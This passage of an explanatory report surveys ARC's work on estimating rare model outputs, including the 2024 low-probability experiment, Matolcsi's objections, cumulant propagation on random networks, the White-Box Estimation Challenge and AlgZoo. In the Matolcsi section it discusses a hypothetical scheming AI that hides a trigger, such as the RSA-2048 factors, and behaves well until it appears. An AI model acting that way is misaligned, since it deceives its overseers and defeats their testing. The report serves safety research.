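4. After 256 batches, average the corrected hits from all of them.

ITGIS can miss tokens that matter only in combination, for example if the target scores highly only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles these better by taking a random walk through whole inputs:

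1. Start from a random input and choose one position in it.
2. Use gradients to propose a replacement token that is likely to raise the target's score.
3. Accept or reject the replacement by a rule that makes the walk favour inputs with high target scores, while still taking their original probabilities into account.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and average the corrected hits from the rest.

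The other two methods don't look for an input that produces the target. They record the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from it, which the researchers call activation extrapolation. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the one inspired by ARC's presumption of independence, uses the 512 numbers that each model computes just before its final scores:

1. Record these numbers for 65,536 random inputs, and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated.
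2. Find the smallest departure from average activity that would make the target win.
3. Split each recording into a part that points in this direction and a remainder.
4. Pair every such part with every remainder, including those from other inputs, and report the fraction of pairs in which the target wins.

Pairing the first part of each recording with the second part of every recording turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting avoids checking them one by one. But this method treats the two parts as independent when they are only known to be uncorrelated. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simpler baseline, measures how far the target's score usually falls below the highest score, then uses a bell curve to estimate how often the gap would close.

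Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a formula called Itakura–Saito loss:

Loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

In this formula, p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores about 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input, and lower is better.

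| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best on average. ITGIS came first on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. However, QLD beat MHIS on Spanish text at all three sizes. On this budget, ordinary sampling can do little better than a constant guess. QLD clearly improved on that guess, but its advantage shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four.

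### What the ranking meant for ARC

The result was a setback for ARC, because the method based on its own ideas lost to methods that search over inputs. In his talk, Hilton said that these "black-box" methods were currently ahead, but that looking inside the model still gave a significant benefit over naive sampling. He also called the distinction between the two approaches a little arbitrary, since the search methods use gradients, which depend on the network's internals, while QLD uses only the last layer. He hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

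The experiment was therefore a limited test of ARC's agenda, because QLD had no explanation of the network to work from. It was a fairer test of the presumption of independence, which did badly. When the researchers gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind the search methods. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy. QLD has one advantage that the scores don't reflect, because it can use the same runs for all 256 targets, whereas the search methods have to start again for each one.

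Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because search must fail in some cases. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody has a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen string, so a search would give an estimate of zero for the probability that a random input produces it. Treating the output as random instead gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

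ARC's researchers also wanted a new way to train models. To train a model to lower a search-based estimate, developers would have to find inputs that cause the failure and train on those, which is essentially adversarial training. An estimate based on activations might let developers reduce the probability of failures that nobody knows how to trigger.

Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that activation methods will work on real models. The experiment was also very different from the failures ARC worries about, since a developer worried about a single token could just block it. A practical method would have to cover long chains of output, and perhaps a model that runs other programs and reads the results. When an audience member raised this, Hilton agreed that it sounded "scarily ambitious".

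ARC responded by going back to much simpler networks with random weights. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that its matching sampling principle holds for realistic transformers.

Even a method that matched the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough for rare failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion and the budget is 65,536 runs, sampling will almost always give an estimate of zero, so a program that always answers zero would do just as well. To estimate such failures, ARC needs a method that does much better than sampling, which it hopes to achieve on trained networks.

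### Later work on rare outputs

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the 2024 experiment's models, inputs and true probabilities, but objected to how that experiment adjusted its estimates. The adjustment formula had to be fitted using true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The adjustment also hid a weakness of the search methods, which often found no input for the rarest targets and returned zero. The paper proposed a different loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

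They also developed a method that works on activations. It starts with a population of points drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's recorded activity, and scores each point by how close the target is to winning. The method discards the points that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random without letting their scores fall below that threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target wins. The estimate is the product of the fractions of points kept in each round. If the method kept one point in ten each time, nine rounds would give a probability of one in a billion.

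The new method beat all the 2024 methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model, when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. QLD beat the new method when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, because QLD tends to overestimate. The 2024 ranking therefore depended partly on how the researchers scored the estimates.

This is encouraging for methods that use activations, but less so for ARC's agenda. The new method still assumes that unseen activity follows a distribution fitted to recorded activity, an assumption that ARC's definition of a mechanistic estimate rules out. Some of the points it finds may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark is also unreliable for the rarest targets, because a probability of one in a billion means only about four hits in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu estimate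 the resulting error at about 48%.

Recent work has studied complete responses instead of single tokens. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures how likely each query in a small set is to produce a given behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to forecast how the risk will grow when people send the model many more queries. *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (Angell et al., 2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular prompt by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then correcting for the change. *Rare event analysis of large language models* (Dorman et al., 2026) uses random walks through whole completions.

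These methods are closer to what AI companies need today, but they wouldn't necessarily catch Hilton's 2032 model. A forecast needs some sign of the behaviour in the queries researchers have tested, and that model might show none. Estimating the risk for one prompt doesn't help much either if nobody knows which prompt contains the trigger.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and contributed some theory to the 2024 experiment. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi (2025) calls the outcome a negative result for ARC's methods, though he likes the paper reporting it. A reply in the online exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* makes the same judgement but adds that these were only first experiments and not conclusive.

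One of his objections concerns inputs from the real world. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the model will fail about once in 125 billion prompts. If they always occur together, it will fail once in 5,000. The failure rate depends on how people write prompts, so studying the network, however thoroughly, would not settle it.

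ARC answered that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the explanation should include this. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but points out that a model has probably not learned how often it will receive a prompt that triggers some odd misbehaviour. Estimates held to this standard would therefore do little to help predict failures in everyday use.

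He is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a quantity to minimize in training, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be useful. But he doubts that anyone could describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic, especially without knowing what the failure would look like. The estimates would also have to be very reliable, or training might lower them without making the model safer.

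An AI system could also choose a trigger that no distribution is likely to contain. Matolcsi uses an old example of Christiano's, in which the system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise today. Checking the factors is easy, so the system would recognise them once people had enough computing power to find them. Before then, any distribution developers could construct would give the right factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate would be too close to zero to affect training.

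According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this problem and expects to need a more sophisticated version of the method. In the comments under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first essay in his sequence, someone from ARC listed the problem among the objections that worried them most, but said Christiano still thought ARC could resolve them all. Hilton suggests a possible way round it in his talk. Developers might describe a distribution they can't sample from, such as all inputs that a cryptographic function turns into a long string of zeros, and an estimator might be able to work from the description. In the same way, they could ask what the model would do if it saw the correct factors of RSA-2048, though they would first have to think of that trigger.

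Matolcsi worries most that the estimates may be impossible. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and trying to estimate how likely it is to write a story of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the internet while it writes, the estimate also depends on what it finds there.

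ARC would again reply that it only has to know as much as the model does. Matolcsi says he tried hard for a year to understand what this meant and still can't explain it. If it means finding out what probability a scheming model assigns to encountering its own trigger, he thinks ARC faces ELK again, the problem it started with.

Someone who had returned to ARC gave a clearer answer in a 2026 comment under the same essay. The comment said that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to treat facts as given only when they come from data with an unknown distribution. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing its queen reduces a chess model's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. This doesn't solve the problem of the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, because 10,000 samples contain too few of them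 to show how the three properties are related. But the ten dictionary words come from a known distribution, so ARC's methods would have to be able to answer Matolcsi's question about ChatGPT if ChatGPT had no internet access.

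## Whether ARC's methods beat sampling on random networks

ARC's clearest successes are with untrained networks. For networks with random weights and a few wide layers, ARC's algorithms estimate the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of arithmetic. They lose this advantage as networks get deeper. In a 2026 contest on deep networks that ARC helped run, the best first-phase entries were mostly improved forms of sampling.

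Random networks do nothing useful, but every network has random weights before training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects that step to be much harder.

### Half-spaces and random products

ARC began with a geometry problem, which it described in its 2025 progress report. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, how likely is another random direction to be within 90° of all of them? Each of the k directions defines a half-space, so this probability is the fraction of the space that lies in all k half-spaces. It's also the probability that k neurons in a one-layer network are all active.

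The presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ, because a random direction has an even chance of falling in each half-space. The true answer depends on the angles between the directions. For two directions separated by an angle θ, it is (180° − θ)/360°, which is 1/4 if they are at right angles but 1/3 if they are 60° apart. With many directions there is no such convenient formula, so ARC's algorithm builds up an approximation:

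1. Start with a function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by a function that equals 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside.
3. Replace the result with the closest polynomial of low degree.
4. Do the same for each remaining half-space, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

Step 3 stops the calculation from growing exponentially but loses some information. If the budget allows N samples, the algorithm uses polynomials of the largest degree d for which nᵈ is no more than N. In 100 dimensions with a budget of a million samples, the degree would be 3.

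ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends this to other problems that involve multiplying many random factors together. The algorithm only has to track the parts of the product so far that are likely to affect the final average. It can calculate in advance which parts those are from the distribution of the remaining factors.

ARC applied the method to random logical formulas made of clauses like "A or B or not C". Each clause rules out one eighth of the possible settings of the variables, so if the clauses were independent, a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of the settings would satisfy all k clauses. The algorithm improves on this estimate by accounting for variables that appear in several clauses.

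ARC also tried matrix permanents. To calculate a permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the results for every possible choice. A 10 × 10 matrix already has about 3.6 million choices.

ARC says its methods roughly match or beat sampling on these problems, up to logarithmic factors, except for permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s, where they are "further behind". Its 2025 report also listed permanents of matrices of 1s and −1s as solved, but ARC now calls that case trivial because the terms are uncorrelated.

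These methods require a lot of symmetry. In 2025 ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions came from an arbitrary normal distribution or from a learning algorithm.

### Carrying averages through a network

ARC's main result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), mostly with ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, set out to estimate the average output of a particular random MLP when its inputs are independent and normally distributed. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is a different researcher from the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 experiment on rare outputs.)

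Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the distribution of each layer's values forward to the next layer, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the neurons, and second-order cumulants are their variances and the covariances between pairs. For a normal distribution, or bell curve, all higher-order cumulants are zero, so the third- and fourth-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from that shape.

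The user chooses the highest order to track, K. With K = 2, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. If the means are μ and the covariance matrix is Σ, the new means are Wμ and the new covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for the values it is given.
3. Treat each result as a bell curve with its new mean and variance, and use standard formulas to find the mean and variance after ReLU.
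4. Multiply the covariance between each pair of neurons by the probability that each of them is active. This gives the approximate covariance after ReLU.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, multiply by the final weight matrix, and report the means.

We can follow this in a very small network. Take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and estimate the average of

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)).

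ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The difference between them therefore has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826, all exact apart from rounding.

If the difference followed a bell curve, the average after the outer ReLU would be 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329. The correct answer is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is about 17% too high. The difference doesn't follow a bell curve closely because it is exactly zero when both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

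Tracking the third cumulant wouldn't help, since the third cumulants of the two inner units cancel. The fourth cumulants add up to about 0.559. The correction for a fourth cumulant κ₄ and a standard deviation σ is

−κ₄ / (24σ³√(2π)),

which comes to −0.017 and lowers the estimate to 0.313. That is closer, but still 11% too high, so one more term doesn't fix a network this narrow.

Wide layers make the approximation much better. A neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, and the sum of many independent contributions roughly follows a bell curve. If the outer unit took 256 inner units instead of two, half with positive weights and half with equal negative ones, the error from assuming a bell curve would be about 0.04% instead of 17%. In general, this error falls as 1/n, where n is the width, so the squared error falls as 1/n². Tracking more cumulants makes it fall faster still.

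Neurons in a real random network share inputs and so are slightly correlated, which is why the algorithm needs the covariances. For K above 2, it also has to combine many higher cumulants at each ReLU, using a formula that adds up the ways groups of neurons can be related. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries and a fourth-order table has about 4.3 billion, though many are repeats.

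Christiano and his colleagues described the general method in 2022, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that trained small image classifiers using means and covariances. But a straightforward version does worse than sampling, because approximations that work well for pairs of different neurons work badly for a neuron paired with itself. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance doesn't. The 2026 algorithm therefore handles variances and similar terms separately, and it also tracks one extra number when K is odd. When the researchers removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm did worse than sampling.

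ARC says it found these details because it chose to compare its methods with sampling. This supports Neyman's claim that the benchmark made the research more productive, since an estimate without the adjustments could look reasonable until someone compared it with sampling at several widths.

### What the theorem covers

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε². Each run of an MLP takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can match this time. When the target squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller, a version that stores the largest table in compressed form takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

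Ignoring constant factors, cumulant propagation with K = 2 takes as much computing as running the network n times, where n is the network's width. With that much computing, sampling has a squared error of about 1/n of the output's variance, while cumulant propagation has about 1/n². At width 256, those would be 1/256 and 1/65,536.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent and normally distributed, with variance 2/n.
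- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows without limit.
- The activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not. The researchers believe they could extend the proof to general activation functions.
- The target error can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The guarantee is also an average over random weights, so the algorithm may do badly on some networks. And a factor of n doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width, because the constants could be large, so the researchers had to test that separately.

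### What happened at realistic sizes

They tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, and found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

At width 256, the compressed versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. The Alignment Research Center says that in the best cases with four layers, the algorithms needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs that sampling did for the same error. They beat sampling across budgets that differed by a factor of ten million. The researchers also tried a standard improvement to sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, but it reduced the error by at most a factor of 10.

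The algorithms compare somewhat better with sampling when measured in FLOPs than in running time. They often took longer to run than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. Wu and colleagues expect further engineering to solve this.

The results for rare events matter more to ARC's purpose. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value was above 3, so the average output was a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as much compute as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

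This result is much better than ARC's in 2024, when its method for language models lost to methods that search for the rare input. But the setting is also far easier. These networks were untrained, so their rare outputs came from many small random contributions rather than from a hidden trigger.

Wu and colleagues also used an estimate of this kind to train a network of width 8 to copy a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable once the smaller network's weights were no longer random. If so, the problem that ARC has to solve for trained networks appeared even in this small test.

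### Where depth defeats the method

On networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. They generally did badly on narrow, deep networks, where tracking more cumulants could make them worse.

Each layer adds a small error, which carries into the next layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L layers, the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by 4 when K = 2, by 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4. Their measurements roughly fit this pattern. Sampling runs the whole network exactly each time, so its error doesn't grow with depth.

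At any fixed depth, ARC's methods regain their advantage over sampling once the network is wide enough, as the theorem implies. But ARC has no method that matches sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. It also hasn't solved the problem for narrow networks, where a user wants more and more accuracy at a fixed width. The researchers believe somebody can find a method whose error doesn't grow with depth, and in May 2026 ARC opened a contest to find one.

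### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. According to AIcrowd, an entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average value of every neuron, though only the last layer counts towards the ranking. Entries may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

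The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers, and Phase 1 used networks of the same width with 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 changed the networks' shape again.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network | 272 billion FLOPs | 2.2 trillion FLOPs |
| Prizes for the best scores | $40,000 | $80,000 |
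| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Each budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, by a simple count of multiplications and additions. AIcrowd multiplies an entry's mean squared error by the fraction of the budget it uses, or by one half if that fraction is smaller, and the lowest score wins. Plain sampling gains nothing by stopping early, because half as many samples give twice the error. A mechanistic method that needs little computation can halve its score.

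The organisers count FLOPs with their own software so that faster hardware and optimised code give as little advantage as possible. ARC warned from the start that contestants could cheat the counter, and the Phase 2 rules forbid any computation outside it.

ARC awards the prize for ideas at its own discretion. It says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in ones that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. A separate prize makes sense because ARC might not learn the most from the idea behind the best score.

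### Sampling came out ahead in Phase 1

AIcrowd reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". AIcrowd receives the code of every entry, so its account is better evidence than anything the contestants wrote about one another.

The contestants' accounts agree with it. One of them surveyed the published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model, and concluded that sampling methods led among them and that cumulant methods were no longer competitive at this depth. The survey couldn't cover the whole field, because people competing for the score prizes had good reason to keep their methods secret, and those at the top of the leaderboard published nothing.

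Five days later, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) added the write-ups that had appeared since. The table gives some scores that contestants reported, in units of 10⁻⁷. The figures for plain sampling and for skye_nygaard's entry come from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), and the others come from the updated survey.

| Method | Contestant | Score (lower is better) |
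|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimate | Team Puffi | 16.5 |
| Plain random sampling | Reference | 6.47 |
| Fixed set of input directions | skye_nygaard | 1.55 |
| Fixed directions, skipping neurons that rarely matter | kaileh57 | 0.97 |
| Fixed directions with a mechanistic correction | Team Puffi | 0.91 |

Several of the successful entries relied on the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output. The average output over all inputs is therefore the average length of an input multiplied by the average output over all directions. The average length has an exact formula, so contestants only had to average over directions. They used a known arrangement of 66,048 directions spread very evenly through 256-dimensional space, instead of choosing directions at random, and used arithmetic shortcuts to run the network on all of them within the budget.

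Although the directions are not chosen at random, ARC would still count this as sampling, because the program relies on untested inputs behaving like the tested ones.

According to the updated survey, kaileh57 also claims to have proved that in an idealised, very wide network of this depth, no other fixed set of the same number of directions, with no negative weights, could lower the error by more than about 0.02%. If the proof is right, contestants can gain almost nothing by choosing better fixed directions. Further progress would have to come from more efficient computation, adapting to the particular network, or combining sampling with another method.

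Team Puffi's best entry was such a combination. It runs the network on the fixed directions and also makes a mechanistic estimate of the averages at the ninth layer. The gap between that estimate and the average over the fixed directions shows roughly how unrepresentative the directions are for this network, and the program uses it to correct its answer at the last layer. The team reported that this correction reduced the final error by 17.6% and improved the result on 34 of 50 networks. Cumulant methods therefore helped in Phase 1 by improving a sampling method.

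All of these scores are provisional. AIcrowd was still rerunning Phase 1 entries on private networks when it opened Phase 2. A participant had pointed out in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one entry used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This would be very unlikely unless its author had tuned it to the public set. The updated survey reports that two entries with implausibly good scores disappeared from the public leaderboard when Phase 1 closed, without a technical explanation.

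### Why the mechanistic entries fell behind

Contestants who tried ARC's approach found much the same problem with depth that ARC had described, but worse. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant measured a 46-fold gain from ARC's K = 3 method at a depth of 4, but only a 1.3-fold gain at a depth of 32, where the method was also unstable. With K = 4, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The contestant traced the problem with depth to errors in the means. In random networks of this kind, each layer passes on these errors without shrinking or magnifying them, so they accumulate over all 32 layers.

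Team Puffi made some progress on this. Its purely mechanistic entry tracks cumulants up to the third order and keeps only a compressed description of the fourth. In the team's tests, its error at the last layer was 77% lower than with ARC's K = 3 method and 48% lower than with K = 4, and it used roughly 1/200 of the compute of K = 4. Its error also grew more slowly with depth, rising as about the 2.2 power of the depth, compared with 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4. The exponents for K = 3 and K = 4 are fairly close to the 3 and 4 that ARC's researchers conjectured.

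ARC hoped the contest would produce this kind of improvement, but the method's error was still about eight times that of the fixed directions on the same networks. The team had also fitted its constants to 160 public networks, which makes the method less purely mechanistic than ARC would like.

Another contestant's experiment suggests that the approach might still work at this depth. According to jamesrahenry's summary, trim_qewas found that a program given the true means and covariances at every layer would score about 0.55 on the table's scale, better than all the entries listed there. If that's correct, means and covariances contain enough information to beat those entries, and the difficulty is calculating them accurately through 32 layers. But the leaderboard had scores better than 0.55, so a method limited to means and covariances couldn't have won.

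### What Phase 1 means for ARC's claim

Under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic method only has to match plain random sampling. Wu and colleagues at ARC conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given a record of how any trained or selected weights were produced. Their intuition is that checking inputs blindly should never work better than deliberately choosing what to check. The conjecture also covers the fixed directions and even Team Puffi's hybrid.

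Phase 1 doesn't refute either claim, since both are about whether a good mechanistic method exists, not whether anyone has found it. But it counts somewhat against ARC, because random networks are supposed to be the easy case, methods scored better if they used less computing, and contestants could start from ARC's published code. At a depth of 32, Team Puffi's mechanistic method did worse than even plain sampling. However, the contest lasted only a few weeks, and sampling is easier to improve in small steps.

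The contest also gave ARC an early look at how people and AI systems work together to lower a score. ARC had encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to learn whether AI can make progress on problems with a clear score. Many did, and much of the effort went into refining sampling, so Christiano's plan to hand technical work to AI systems risks rewarding the wrong kind of method.

AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the researchers' conjecture about depth is right, the squared error with K = 3 should fall by a factor of about 500 relative to the variance of the output. Plain sampling should do no better than before, because the budget still allows only about 65,000 runs. Mechanistic methods therefore have a much better chance in Phase 2, but a win would be on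 networks closer to the ones where ARC already had an advantage.

AIcrowd set 17 October 2026 as the deadline for Phase 2 entries, and a participant wrote under the announcement that the winners would be named on 15 November. No final results for either phase appear to be public yet.

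## Whether explanations of trained networks can be found

ARC is betting that explanations exist and that finding one is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives the second, riskier bet less than even odds. His evidence in *Returning to ARC* is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising facts by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small changes to its weights, now finds much more complex behaviours. Christiano hopes it could also find the explanations, if somebody knew how to set up the search.

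The comparison with mathematics may make ARC's bet look more promising than it is. Someone who notices a surprising fact about prime numbers usually knows a lot about prime numbers already, whereas gradient descent can produce a working network without anybody learning how it works. Christiano calls the bet a hypothesis about how the effort needed to find a network and the effort needed to explain it grow with scale. So far, ARC can test it only on very small networks.

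### How ARC grades an explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on one of four kinds of simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 3, 9, 5, for example, the network should choose the third position. The numbers are drawn from a bell curve, so the network's accuracy is a purely mathematical quantity.

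For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy mechanistically. Someone who knows only that a network has to choose among ten positions might guess that it is right 10% of the time. ARC would count even this guess as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

ARC grades these estimates either by comparing them with sampling or by surprise accounting. Under surprise accounting, it claims to fully understand a network only if the total surprise is no larger than the optimisation that went into the network. ARC generally considers this standard harder to meet than matching sampling, and now concentrates on the comparison with sampling.

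An estimate for a single network could be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, repeating this many times, and averaging the squared error over the altered networks. Training new networks from different random starting points would be better, but it takes more compute.

### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to pick the position of the smaller one. It is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates the same neurons at each step. This one has two, u and v.

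ARC's analysis also led it to a version, built by hand, that never makes a mistake. It's easiest to start with that one:

1. Read x₀. Set u to ReLU(x₀) and v to ReLU(−x₀).
2. Read x₁. Set u to ReLU(−u + v + x₁) and v to ReLU(u − v − x₁), using the old values of u and v on the right.
3. Give the first position a score of u − v and the second a score of v − u. Choose the higher score.

After the first step, u − v always equals x₀. The second step therefore sets u to ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v to ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so only the neuron matching the larger number can be active. If the numbers are 3 and 5, u and v are 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

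The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly uneven. To find out how often this causes mistakes, ARC subtracts the first position's score from the second's. The difference always has the form

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. The network should make Δ positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

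On a graph with x₀ on one axis and x₁ on the other, the formula for Δ changes at the edges of six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, only one neuron is active at the end, and the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, both neurons are active, and the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

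The line at which the network changes its answer is therefore tilted slightly away from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong for any pair of numbers that falls between the two. The tilt is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian on each side of the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is roughly

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

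ARC then adds up the surprise. Checking the signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, adds 14 bits. Checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four easy wedges adds 4 more. The near-equality in the other two wedges adds about 11 bits per wedge, which brings the total to 40.

The true total may be slightly below 40 bits, because the four comparisons in the easy wedges follow from size checks ARC has already counted, but 36 bits would lead to the same conclusion. Training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ close together to get such a low error rate, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network. ARC is fairly comfortable claiming that it fully understands the network.

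### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC's method for the smallest network was close to brute force because it checked the wedges one by one. The number of these regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the same method would soon take longer than sampling. It would also accumulate more bits of surprise than the weights contain. The table compares the three networks ARC describes.

| | Two numbers | Three numbers | Ten numbers |
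|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Parameters | 10 | 32 | 432 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Far more efficient | Roughly as efficient | No adequate estimate |
| Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | 100% | 99.99% | 99% |

For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, the largest for which it makes that claim, though it is less sure than with the smallest one.

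For the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for groups of neurons that work together. It found that neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. If the sequence begins 2, 5, 3, the two neurons go through these values:

- After the 2, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 2.
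- After the 5, neuron 2 holds 2 and neuron 4 holds 3.
- After the 3, neuron 2 holds 5 and neuron 4 holds 0.

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum so far and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar, but each excludes one recent number from the maximum. This is useful because excluding the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC built its own network that excludes each of the ten numbers in turn, and it was right 99% of the time.

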